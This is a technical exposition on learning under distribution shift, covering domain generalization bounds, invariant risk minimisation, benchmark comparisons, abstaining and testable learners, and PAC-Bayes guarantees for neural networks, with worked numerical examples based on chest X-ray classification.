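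For s = 1 and a = 4, the error is about n_P^(−1/2) from the source alone and n_Q^(−2/3) from the target alone. With both it is (n_P·n_Q)^(−1/3), as long as n_Q lies between √n_P and n_P. With 100,000 source samples, and ignoring constants:

| Target samples | Source alone | Target alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.046 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |
| 5,600 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0012 |
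| 30,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Only about 10 of the 100,000 source inputs are below 0.1, compared with about 100 of the 1,000 target inputs. The target sample covers that region, and the much larger source sample gives a precise estimate elsewhere. Combining the samples helps most when either one alone would do equally well.

In simulations with 3,000 to 100,000 source samples, the gain grew with sample size at close to the predicted rate, and it did not grow in the cases where the theory predicts no growth. The predicted growth is slow, though, at only about 15% to 25% over that whole range, depending on the setting.

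Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) study when combining source and target samples helps for a fixed class H. In the earlier example, lung opacity and a scanner mark always agree at the source. Suppose that each is a score, that H contains thresholds on either score, and that the two scores are unrelated at the target, where half the films show pneumonia and only opacity predicts it. A learner using only source data may pick a scanner threshold, which would be wrong half the time. Suppose also that 250 target labels alone give an excess error of 0.2, and that the source sample fixes a threshold on either score to within 0.01. The target labels are enough to rule out every scanner threshold, and the learner can then use the source sample to choose an opacity threshold with an excess target error of about 0.01, compared with 0.2 from the target labels alone.

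Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a gain like this is impossible when both the loss and the class are convex, as in linear regression. For other problems, they give a method that achieves the gain where it exists and, up to constants, never does worse than using the better sample alone. For each sample, the method lists the predictors whose errors are statistically indistinguishable from the lowest on that sample, then returns any predictor on both lists. If there is none, it returns the predictor with the lowest source error from a shortened target list. The lists are easy to compute for linear regression, where no gain is possible, but the paper leaves open whether they are practical for other models.

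## What can be guaranteed for a domain that was never sampled?

A company that sells an X-ray classifier to hundreds of hospitals cannot collect X-rays from each of them first, so it trains on data from a few and ships the same classifier to the rest. Researchers call this problem domain generalization, in which the learner has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. Below, k is the number of source domains and m is the number of labelled examples from each.

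No guarantee is possible without some assumption about the new domain. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* that for any fixed predictor one can construct a distribution on which its error is high. *Rural Readiness* (2026) therefore sets the weaker goal of being competitive on the new domain with the classifiers whose error is at most β on every source domain. Meeting this goal is useful only if those classifiers also do well on the new domain.

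Stronger guarantees rest on one of three assumptions: that all domains are random draws from one distribution over domains, that the new domain is close to a mixture of the source domains, or that some relation between features and label is the same in every domain.

### Domains drawn at random

Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied the first assumption in 2011, with blood tests in mind. A flow cytometer measures thousands of cells from each patient, and an expert marks the cells of a certain type. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. In their model, one draws a domain at random and then draws examples from it. A new patient is another domain drawn the same way. The k training domains are a sample of size k, and a learner can overfit to them just as it can to individual examples. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and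 colleagues, 2017) develops the model further.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) make both kinds of overfitting explicit in *Finding lost DG*. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every h in H satisfies

average error over new domains ≤ average training error + 2R_mk + 2R_k + 3·√[ ln(2/δ)/(2mk) ] + 3·√[ ln(2/δ)/(2k) ]

R_j is the Rademacher complexity of H on j examples. More films from the same hospitals shrink the terms with mk, but not the terms with k alone. At 95% confidence the two square roots are:

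| Hospitals | Films from each | Term in examples | Term in domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.014 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

With five hospitals, the bound is vacuous no matter how many films there are. The complexity term R_k loosens it further. If H can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on five films, 2R_5 alone is 1.

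Five hospitals would be too few even with better constants in the bound. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, describe a predictor that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest, so its average error is 25%. The probability that five random hospitals all come from the three quarters where it is perfect is 0.75⁵, or 24%. When that happens, the predictor makes no mistakes on the training films, however many each hospital sent. It takes 11 hospitals to bring that probability below 5%.

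The same example shows why a bound on the average error may not be enough for a particular hospital. Li and colleagues convert their average bound A into a bound of A + √(A·(1 − κ)/κ) that holds for all but a share κ of domains. If the average error is 1%, this guarantees an error of at most 45% at 95% of hospitals. Markov's inequality uses only the average and guarantees at most 20%. Its bound is at least as tight whenever the converted bound is below 1. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) instead bounds the proportion of new domains on which a predictor does well, but that bound also needs many domains to be tight.

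Dwork and colleagues ask how many training domains are enough to keep the error below a threshold τ on nearly all new ones. They assume only that some predictor in H has an error of at most τ − α on every domain, and their learner minimises its error on the worst training domain. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains that H can split in every possible way, where for each split some predictor has an error below τ − α on one group and above τ on the other. The dimension is at most of order d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension of H, and some problems reach that limit. If the domains are similar enough, it is 1 however rich H is. A flexible network therefore doesn't necessarily need data from thousands of hospitals, but relying on fewer for this reason requires knowing that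 the hospitals are similar.

The predictor of Blanchard and colleagues also takes an unlabelled sample from the new domain as input, so it can apply a different rule at each hospital without retraining. If the labelling rule is a function of the input distribution, the best such predictor is optimal on every domain without any labels from it. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because they rely on two targets with the same input distribution and different labels, which the condition rules out. The predictor can learn from the training domains how the labelling rule depends on the input distribution, but the bound still has a term that shrinks only as 1/√k.

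In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) assume that p(y|x) is stable or changes smoothly with p(x). Their method transforms the data to bring the source domains closer together while keeping the information about the label. Their bound on the squared gap between training and expected error contains the remaining variance between source domains, plus terms proportional to 1/m (up to logarithms) and 1/k. They tested the method on blood cells from 30 patients, leaving one patient out at a time. It raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the pooled data from 92.0% to 92.7%, and that of a classifier with the extra unlabelled input from 93.2% to 94.8%. These gains are small compared with the standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

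### A new domain near a mixture of old ones

A company with five hospitals might prefer to assume that a new one resembles a blend of those it has. Albuquerque and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) restate it with the HΔH-divergence in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*. Let S_1, …, S_k be the sources, e_i(h) the error on S_i, and λ_i the joint error for S_i and the target T. For any non-negative weights φ_i that sum to 1,

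e_T(h) ≤ Σ φ_i·e_i(h) + ½ min_M d_HΔH(M, T) + ½ max_{i,j} d_HΔH(S_i, S_j) + Σ φ_i·λ_i

where M ranges over all mixtures of the sources. The proof has three steps.

1. Apply the single-source bound to each S_i and average the results with the weights φ_i.
2. By the triangle inequality, replace the distance from S_i to T with the distance from S_i to the nearest mixture plus the distance from that mixture to T.
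3. The average distance from the sources to a mixture is at most the distance between the two sources that are farthest apart.

The original theorem uses the weights of the nearest mixture, and its last term compares labelling rules instead of using the joint errors. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training domains matters as well as the amount of data, because a new domain is more likely to fall near a mixture of them when they are more diverse. They also use the bound to motivate adversarial training that makes the source domains indistinguishable from one another.

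That second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because if T is exactly a mixture of the sources, labels included, its error is the same weighted average of the source errors, regardless of the distance between sources. Take the earlier predictor, which gets 2% of standing films and 20% of bedside films wrong. One training hospital has 90% standing films and the other has 10%, so its errors there are 3.8% and 18.2%. A new hospital with equal numbers of both kinds is an equal mixture of the two, so the error there is 11%. If H can tell standing from bedside films, half the divergence between the training hospitals is 0.8, so the bound is at least 91%. The bound includes the distance between sources because the mixture weights are unknown. The largest source error, 18.2%, is an upper bound for every mixture and doesn't depend on that distance.

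Outside the mixtures, the guarantee weakens with distance. A hospital with 95% bedside films lies just beyond the second training hospital, and half the divergence between them is 0.05. The bound is therefore 0.182 + 0.05 plus a joint error, while the true error is 0.191. If all the training films are of adults and the new hospital treats only children, half the divergence from every mixture is 1, provided that classifiers in H can be used to separate children's films from adults'. The bound is then at least 1, and the true error could be anything.

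For rich data such as images, the bound tends to be vacuous. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and if H contains such networks, a new hospital would probably be far from every mixture of the sources. Learned features can reduce this distance, but aligning the sources with one another doesn't ensure that the target is aligned with them. It also shrinks the set of mixtures towards a single distribution, which may leave the target farther outside the set. Nobody can check whether the target has ended up closer or farther away without data from it.

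*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance from the target to a mixture. Its bound has no separate term for labels, so that distance has to compare labels as well as features. The paper also bounds the feature mismatch between a held-out domain and the others by an alignment loss that a network can minimise. But this second bound includes the diameter of the feature space, which no Wasserstein distance can exceed, so lowering the alignment loss never makes the guarantee better than the trivial one.

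### A relation that holds in every domain

The third assumption allows a new domain to lie far from all the old ones, provided that some features keep the same relation to the label. Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 films, half of them with pneumonia. Lung opacity and a scanner mark both predict the label imperfectly:

| Films out of 1,000 in which | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
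|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity agrees with the label | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Scanner mark agrees with the label | 900 | 800 | 100 |

Plain training on the pooled films learns to predict from the mark, because this gives 300 errors on the 2,000 films, while predicting from opacity gives 500. At the new hospital, predicting from the mark gives 900 errors on 1,000 films.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to avoid this. IRM looks for a feature map g such that a single predictor h on top of it is optimal in every training domain:

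minimise Σ e_i(h∘g) over g and h, subject to: for every i, h minimises e_i(h′∘g) over all h′

Here e_i is a loss for predicted probabilities, such as log loss. At hospital A, 450 of the 500 films with the mark show pneumonia, and at hospital B 400 of 500 do. The best probability to predict from the mark is 0.9 at A and 0.8 at B, so no single h is optimal at both. Of the films with an opacity, 375 of 500 show pneumonia at both hospitals, so a single h based on opacity can be optimal at both. IRM therefore uses opacity despite its 25% error at the training hospitals, and has the same error at the new one.

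Now add a second mark, which agrees with the label in 800 films at A and 900 at B, and suppose that the two marks and the opacity err independently. Each mark alone fails the test, but the number of marks on a film passes it:

| Marks on the film | Pneumonia at A | Pneumonia at B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 of 370 | 360 of 370 |
| 1 | 130 of 260 | 130 of 260 |
| 0 | 10 of 370 | 10 of 370 |

IRM can therefore use the number of marks together with the opacity. The best predictor follows the marks when they agree and the opacity when they don't, and it is wrong on 85 films in 1,000 at either hospital. Plain training finds the same predictor. At a new hospital where each mark agrees with the label in 100 films, it is wrong on 855. A third training hospital, where one mark agrees with the label in 900 films and the other in 700, would expose the problem, because 315 of its 330 films with two marks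 would show pneumonia. That is 95%, compared with 97% at the first two hospitals.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, the label shifts the average of some features by the same amount in every domain, and the averages of r other features by amounts that vary between domains. For linear predictors, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable features, given more than r sufficiently varied training domains. With r domains or fewer, it can fail, because some combination of the unstable features looks stable in all of them and lowers the training loss. Such a combination exists because each training domain imposes one equation on its weights, and r weights can satisfy up to r equations.

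Nonlinear predictors can fail even more easily. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that nearly satisfies the practical version of the IRM constraint on the training domains, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different domain, the kind IRM was designed for. An X-ray may carry hundreds of incidental traces of the hospital that took it, so data from five hospitals would leave many misleading combinations of these traces that satisfy the constraint.

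The stable relation must also exist. If hospitals apply the word "pneumonia" by different rules, as Cohen and colleagues found for chest X-rays, even lung opacity relates differently to the label at each hospital. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that a single predictor trained on pooled data is suboptimal in this situation. A predictor that also uses information about the domain can do strictly better.

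### What the benchmarks found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They suspected that inconsistent testing explained many published gains, so they built DomainBed, a test suite that tuned all methods by the same procedure. It covered seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings: on held-out examples from the training domains, on a held-out training domain, or on the test domain itself, which a real user could not do. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average loss. When carefully implemented, ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

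The table gives accuracies that later papers collected for two of these datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras at different locations. For each dataset, the network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the remaining one, and the accuracies are averaged over test domains. The PACS figures are from Yeom and colleagues, and the TerraIncognita figures are from *DGSAM* (2025).

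| Method | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 85.5% | 46.1% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | 83.7% | 46.7% |

Accuracy depends much more on the test domain than on the method. On TerraIncognita, plain training scored 56.9% at one camera location and 35.7% at another. At a third, the uncertainty in its score was ±4.4 points, nearly three times the average gap between plain training and IRM.

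Li and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Under their assumptions, plain training approaches the best predictor in H at a rate of 1/√(mk) + 1/√k, so a method claimed to beat it should have a faster rate or rest on a specific assumption about how domains differ. They argue that the methods in DomainBed differ mainly in how strongly they limit the complexity of the predictor. A predictor for new domains needs stronger limits than one for familiar domains, because it can also overfit to the training domains. They therefore recommend choosing settings by holding out whole domains. Held-out examples from the training domains, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended, give too optimistic an estimate. The bound is too large to be useful for these benchmarks, since its last term is 2.6 with three training domains, as on PACS.

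Some later methods beat the original baseline. SWAD, which looks for solutions where the loss is flat, scored 50.0% on TerraIncognita in the *DGSAM* table. But the baseline also improved. In *What's in a Latent?* (2025), ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of plain training, scored 4.2 points higher than the standard version on PACS and 3.7 points higher on TerraIncognita. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* quotes the claim that ERM++ beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *What's in a Latent?* proposes a method that adds features from an image-generating diffusion model and uses no domain labels. It averaged 66.3% over five datasets, the highest in the paper's main comparison, but the paper compares it with ERM++ separately, and only on PACS and TerraIncognita.

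The question was still open in 2026. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as its reason for repeating the evaluation on models that combine several kinds of input. Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks for a method that handles changes in both class frequencies and appearance.

Large pretrained models make such comparisons harder to interpret. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that the apparent success of these models on domain generalization tasks often comes from data contamination. If the pretraining data included many sketches, then sketches are not a new domain for the model, even if the benchmark excludes them from the task's training set.

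## Can a learner detect that its guarantee does not apply?

The learners discussed so far must classify every target input, even when the source data reveal little about it. A program that reads chest X-rays could instead refer an X-ray to a radiologist, or warn that its accuracy at a new hospital is unknown. Learners that are allowed to decline can have guarantees without any assumption about how target inputs differ from source inputs, but they still need an assumption about the labels.

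### Abstaining on single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study learners that may abstain on some inputs. The learner receives n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. The two input distributions can be anything, but one labelling rule, which must belong to H, applies to both. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a predictor h that makes no errors on the source sample.
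2. Search H for a predictor c that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target sample.
3. If there is one, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining target inputs. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true labelling rule agrees with h on the whole source sample, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining target sample, the search would find the true rule, or another rule that disagrees with h even more, and would not stop. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new source inputs.

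For straight-line classifiers in a plane (VC dimension 3), with 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the theorem limits wrong answers to 32% of target inputs and abstentions to 16% of source inputs. With a million examples of each kind, the limits fall to 3.7% and 1.9%. The limit on wrong answers is a share of all target inputs, so an algorithm that answered only 5% of them could be wrong on nearly three quarters of its answers and still meet the 3.7% limit.

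The guarantee limits abstention only on source inputs because no useful limit can hold for every target. If the new hospital treats only children and the source films are all of adults, abstaining on everything may be the right decision. The abstention rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half of d_1, the total variation distance as defined earlier. If a program can tell almost perfectly which hospital a film came from, this limit is close to 100%. Importance weights can give a tighter limit. If no weight exceeds 9, as in the example with standing and bedside films, a 1.9% abstention rate on the source means at most about 17% on the target.

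Rejectron's guarantee depends on the assumption that the labelling rule belongs to H. In the earlier twelve-point example, with odd source points labelled 0 and even target points, Rejectron would abstain only on point 0, the one even point that a threshold can label 1 without contradicting the source labels. It would answer 0 on the other five even points, and all five answers would be wrong if every even point has label 1. The guarantee does not apply in that case because no threshold labels the odd points 0 and the even points 1, but the learner cannot detect this from the data.

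Without shift, the error of a noise-free learner shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under shift, for some classes, the sum of errors and abstentions can shrink only as √(d/n). Reaching 1% therefore takes on the order of 10,000·d examples instead of 100·d. If noise makes even the best predictor wrong on 1% of inputs in each domain, the sum cannot in general go below a constant times 10%, the square root of 1%.

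In a small test on handwritten letters, the training data contained only lower-case letters, and the target data also included capitals. A variant of the method that decides where to abstain without using labels reached high accuracy and abstained mostly on the capitals. The paper warns against using the method when the source data underrepresent a group of people, because the abstentions could then fall mainly on that group.

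### Accepting or rejecting the whole task

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the best predictor in H on an artificial dataset, which can be computationally hard even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, wanted a guarantee that an efficient algorithm can deliver. Their learner also sees labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but it either accepts and returns a predictor for the whole target or rejects the task. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

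- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its predictor has a target error of at most ε. This version assumes that some predictor in H is perfect in both domains, so that λ = 0. Otherwise the limit also includes a multiple of λ.
- **Completeness:** if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness and completeness are only hard to achieve together, since a learner can be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting. Soundness must hold for every target distribution. Completeness is much weaker, because the learner may reject after any shift, even a harmless one.

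With unlimited computing time, a learner could estimate the HΔH-divergence and accept when it is small. All known algorithms for this take exponential time, even for halfspaces, which are predictors that output 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem by checking simpler properties of the target.

### Matching moments

Suppose the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d variables, and the true rule assigns label 1 to a halfspace and 0 to everything else. If all 10,000 source examples have label 0, "always 0" is the natural predictor. With 95% confidence, the region labelled 1 holds at most 0.03% of the source distribution, so its boundary lies at least τ = 3.4 standard deviations from the centre. But the learner doesn't know in which direction the boundary lies, and all the target inputs could be beyond it.

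Moments can rule that out. A moment is the average of a product of input variables, such as x_1·x_2 or x_1²·x_3², and its degree is the number of factors. For any direction v and any even degree k, Markov's inequality gives

Pr_T[v·x ≥ τ] ≤ E_T[(v·x)^k] / τ^k

Expanding (v·x)^k turns the right-hand side into a weighted sum of moments of degree k. If these moments match the Gaussian's, the average of (v·x)^k is 1 for k = 2, 3 for k = 4, 15 for k = 6 and 105 for k = 8, for every direction v. So one set of checks covers every possible boundary. The table assumes an exact match and 100 input variables.

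| Moments checked up to degree | Target error of "always 0" is at most | Number of moments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5% | 5,150 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 4.6 million |
| 6 | 0.9% | 1.7 billion |
| 8 | 0.5% | 350 billion |

Klivans and colleagues prove that a degree proportional to log(1/ε) is enough. If the source sample contains both labels, their algorithm instead locates the boundary very accurately, then rejects if too many target inputs fall where the remaining candidate halfspaces disagree. The total running time is d^O(log(1/ε)).

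For richer classes and noisy labels, they use moments more directly. The learner fits a polynomial p of degree k to the source labels, coded as −1 and 1, and predicts with its sign. Suppose two other polynomials of degree k, p_down and p_up, enclose the best rule f everywhere and lie close together on average over the source. Then at every input

(p − f)² ≤ 2·(p − p_down)² + 2·(p_up − p_down)²

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match in the two domains, a p that fits well on the source also fits well on the target. The proof bounds the target error by 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%.

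*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduced this guarantee to λ plus the best achievable source error plus a multiple of ε. With λ = 0.05 and a best source error of 0.02, the guarantee falls from 1.6 to 0.07, ignoring ε. The paper's test applies to one trained predictor h, like the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy d_h described earlier. For each product of variables, it compares the average of h(x) times that product between the two domains.

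They also separated training from testing. For intersections of k halfspaces (inputs that satisfy k linear conditions at once) with no label noise, training time grows exponentially with k⁵/ε, but the test takes polynomial time. A company could therefore train the predictor once, and each hospital could run the test on its own inputs. The test measures how many target inputs fall near the predictor's boundary and how many lie far from the centre. It accepts a wide family of targets, including some far from Gaussian, which addresses the weakness in the completeness condition.

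### How much computing it takes

These are running times from the 2023 paper:

| Class | Source inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian and similar | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | λ = 0 | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Any | about d^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | Any | about d^(k⁶/ε²) |
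| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform random bits | Any | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

For convex sets under a Gaussian, and for monotone functions of random bits, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target samples when d is large. At d = 1,000 that is about a trillion samples. Learning either class without shift takes time of order 2^√d, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, so certifying transfer can be much harder than learning.

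*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves computational lower bounds even for a single halfspace. The bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent and moment matching do. The hard case is the one above, in which every source label is 0. The target is either the same Gaussian as the source or a distribution that differs from it in one hidden direction, with some inputs far out but the same low-degree moments. A sound and complete learner would have to tell these two targets apart, and no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can do so.

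For a single halfspace, the difficulty disappears if both labels are reasonably common in the source, but it returns for intersections of two halfspaces. The source labels may closely follow one boundary, while the second is so distant that it affects the labels of almost no source inputs. A learner that ignores the second boundary does well on the source but can do badly on a target with many inputs beyond that boundary.

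A learner that meets the two conditions for a class also meets them for every smaller class inside it, so the lower bounds also hold for richer classes, such as neural networks that can represent two halfspaces. But the bounds are worst-case results for very high accuracy. The proofs for general halfspaces set the allowed error ε to 1/d⁴, which is one error in a hundred million when there are d = 100 variables.

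### Shift multiaccuracy

The guarantee of Chandrasekaran and colleagues still contains the best achievable source error, as well as λ, which already includes the source error of h*. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the first of these by changing what the learner minimises. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

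SMA(h) = max over f in H of ( Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − e_S(f) )

It is small if h disagrees with each f on the target about as often as f is wrong on the source, or less often. The learner can estimate it without target labels. Replacing Pr_T with Pr_S gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error MA(h), which involves only source data. Two inequalities connect these quantities to target error:

SMA(h) ≤ MA(h) + d_h(S, T)

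e_T(h) ≤ SMA(h) + λ

For the first, d_h limits how much the disagreement between h and any f can rise from source to target, and MA(h) limits how far their source disagreement exceeds e_S(f). For the second, take f to be h*, the predictor that attains λ. The target error of h is at most e_T(h*) plus the disagreement between h and h* on the target, and that disagreement is at most e_S(h*) + SMA(h). Together they give

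e_T(h) ≤ MA(h) + d_h(S, T) + λ

The earlier bound had e_S(h) in place of MA(h). With noisy labels, no predictor can make e_S(h) small, but a known algorithm can bring MA(h) close to 0 by calling an ordinary learner repeatedly. The predictor this algorithm returns may answer at random on some inputs.

In the earlier threshold example with 10% label noise and no shift, λ is 0.2 and the earlier bound for the best threshold is 0.3. Suppose a predictor follows the same threshold but flips its answer 10% of the time. Its answers have the same distribution as the labels, so its multiaccuracy error is 0 and the new bound is 0.2. This predictor has the lower bound even though its target error is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the plain threshold.

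Stavropoulos then redefines soundness to require SMA(h) ≤ ε whenever the learner accepts. All the known upper bounds on running time carry over. Meeting the new definition is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels, which gives a stronger lower bound. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, statistical-query algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε), whereas the previous lower bound had only log(1/ε) in the exponent. The best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²).

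The number of samples needed depends on the Rademacher complexity of H under the source distribution, which measures how well H can fit random labels. If this complexity is at most ε with m samples, m times a polynomial in 1/ε samples are enough. If it is still above a constant times ε with m samples, every learner needs at least on the order of √m samples, provided H contains the constant predictors and the reverse of each of its members. For a class that can fit random labels on a million inputs, every learner needs at least about 1,000 samples, while the upper bound guarantees nothing until the sample is well above a million. The lower bound holds even if the source labels are noise-free. The proof shows that such a learner can be used to test whether any predictor in H has a different average on source and target.

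### Changes that the test cannot detect

All these tests use only target inputs, so they can't detect a change in the labels, and λ has to stay in the guarantee, as in the impossibility theorems. Klivans and colleagues proved this in 2023 with a target that has the same input distribution as the source but every label reversed. Completeness requires the learner to accept this target. A predictor that fits the source is then wrong on nearly every target input, but soundness still holds because λ is 1.

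They call this construction contrived, and a complete reversal is unlikely, but smaller changes are plausible, as the relabelled NIH films showed. Suppose two hospitals have identical distributions of films, and the first labels 1.2% of films as pneumonia. The second applies the label more loosely and includes another 5% of films. A test on the films would accept, but a predictor that matched the first hospital's rule perfectly would be wrong on 5% of films at the second and would find only about a fifth of the cases labelled pneumonia there. Labelling 100 random films from the second hospital would reveal at least one of these errors with 99% probability.

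## Do these bounds give informative numbers for neural networks?

These bounds usually don't give informative numbers for neural networks. The worked examples so far used thresholds and lines, for which every term of a bound is easy to calculate. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2022) surveyed 25 published bounds on target error and found that none of the original papers had calculated the whole bound, though some had calculated parts of it, generally for simpler models than neural networks. By their count, 22 of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and 16 are intractable to compute for a neural network.

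### Why the bounds come out above 1

One cause is the networks' large VC dimension. For networks of a common type with p parameters in l layers, it grows at least in proportion to p·l·ln(p/l). One of the networks that Breitholtz and Johansson tested has three layers and just under a million parameters, which puts its VC dimension at about 37 million, ignoring constants. The margin in the VC guarantee falls below 1 only when there are about 18 labelled examples per unit of VC dimension, or nearly 700 million examples here. Their larger source sample had 246,072 examples.

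The divergence poses a different problem because it is a maximum over all pairs of networks in H, and training may not find the pair that reaches it. As with the proxy A-distance, training therefore gives only a lower bound on the divergence, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

λ depends on target labels. Under overlap one could try to estimate it by importance weighting, but Breitholtz and Johansson point out that this means searching for a network with a low joint error. Finding an upper limit on λ is equivalent to the original problem of bounding target error.

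Even if all these terms were computable, the divergence would often be close to its maximum, because small differences add up over many inputs. Take the earlier shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each coordinate of a normal distribution, and suppose H contains halfspaces and a constant predictor. A halfspace whose boundary lies midway between the two means gives a lower limit on half the HΔH-divergence:

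| Coordinates | Distance between means (standard deviations) | ½ divergence is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 coordinates, a predictor that makes no errors in either domain still gets a bound of at least 0.99.

### Measuring how far training moved the network

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the VC dimension with a quantity that depends on the trained network. They cover a distribution Q over predictors, usually the trained weights plus random noise, and compare it with a prior P that doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a constant c between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, the version that Breitholtz and Johansson use says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

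average error of Q ≤ (1/c) · (average sample error of Q) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / (2c(1 − c)n)

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P. If Q and P both add normal noise with standard deviation s to every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s².

For a network with a million weights and a sample error of 2% on 50,000 examples, with s = 0.03, c = ½ and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.13 if training moves each weight by 0.002 and 2.26 if it moves each weight by 0.01. The bound is informative only when the prior is already close to the trained network, and random starting weights are rarely that close.

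One can get a closer prior by spending part of the data on it. Breitholtz and Johansson follow a published recipe:

1. Train the network for one epoch on a share of the source sample, and centre P on the resulting weights.
2. Continue training on the whole source sample for five epochs, and centre Q on the final weights.
3. Compute the bound on the source examples left out of step 1.

The bound stays valid because P doesn't depend on the examples in step 3.

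### Four bounds that allow for a shift

The simplest extension uses importance weights. If no weight exceeds W, dividing the weighted loss by W brings it back between 0 and 1. Applying the bound and multiplying by W again gives

average target error of Q ≤ (1/c) · (average weighted sample error of Q) + W · [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / (2c(1 − c)n)

In the example where each weight moved by 0.002, the bound rises from 0.13 to 1.02 if W is 11 and the weighted sample error is also 2%. The shift multiplies the sampling term, so a modestly loose bound becomes vacuous.

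Two older bounds by Germain and others use a different decomposition. Draw two predictors from Q. When they disagree on a binary label, exactly one of them is wrong, so

average error of Q = ½ · Pr[they disagree] + Pr[both are wrong]

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate how often two draws disagree on the target. The probability that both draws are wrong on the target is at most W times the same probability on the source. The multiplicative bound adds this upper limit to half the target disagreement. For instance, if W is 11 and two draws disagree on 4% of target inputs and are both wrong on 2% of source inputs, the bound is 0.02 + 11 × 0.02 = 0.24 before sampling terms. The additive bound is the source error plus half the change in disagreement plus the change in the probability that both draws are wrong, and this last change depends on target labels.

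The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between source and target inputs to the source error. It assumes covariate shift and that each predictor's expected loss, as a function of the input, is smooth in the sense of the chosen kernel, but it does not require overlap.

### The tests on digits and chest X-rays

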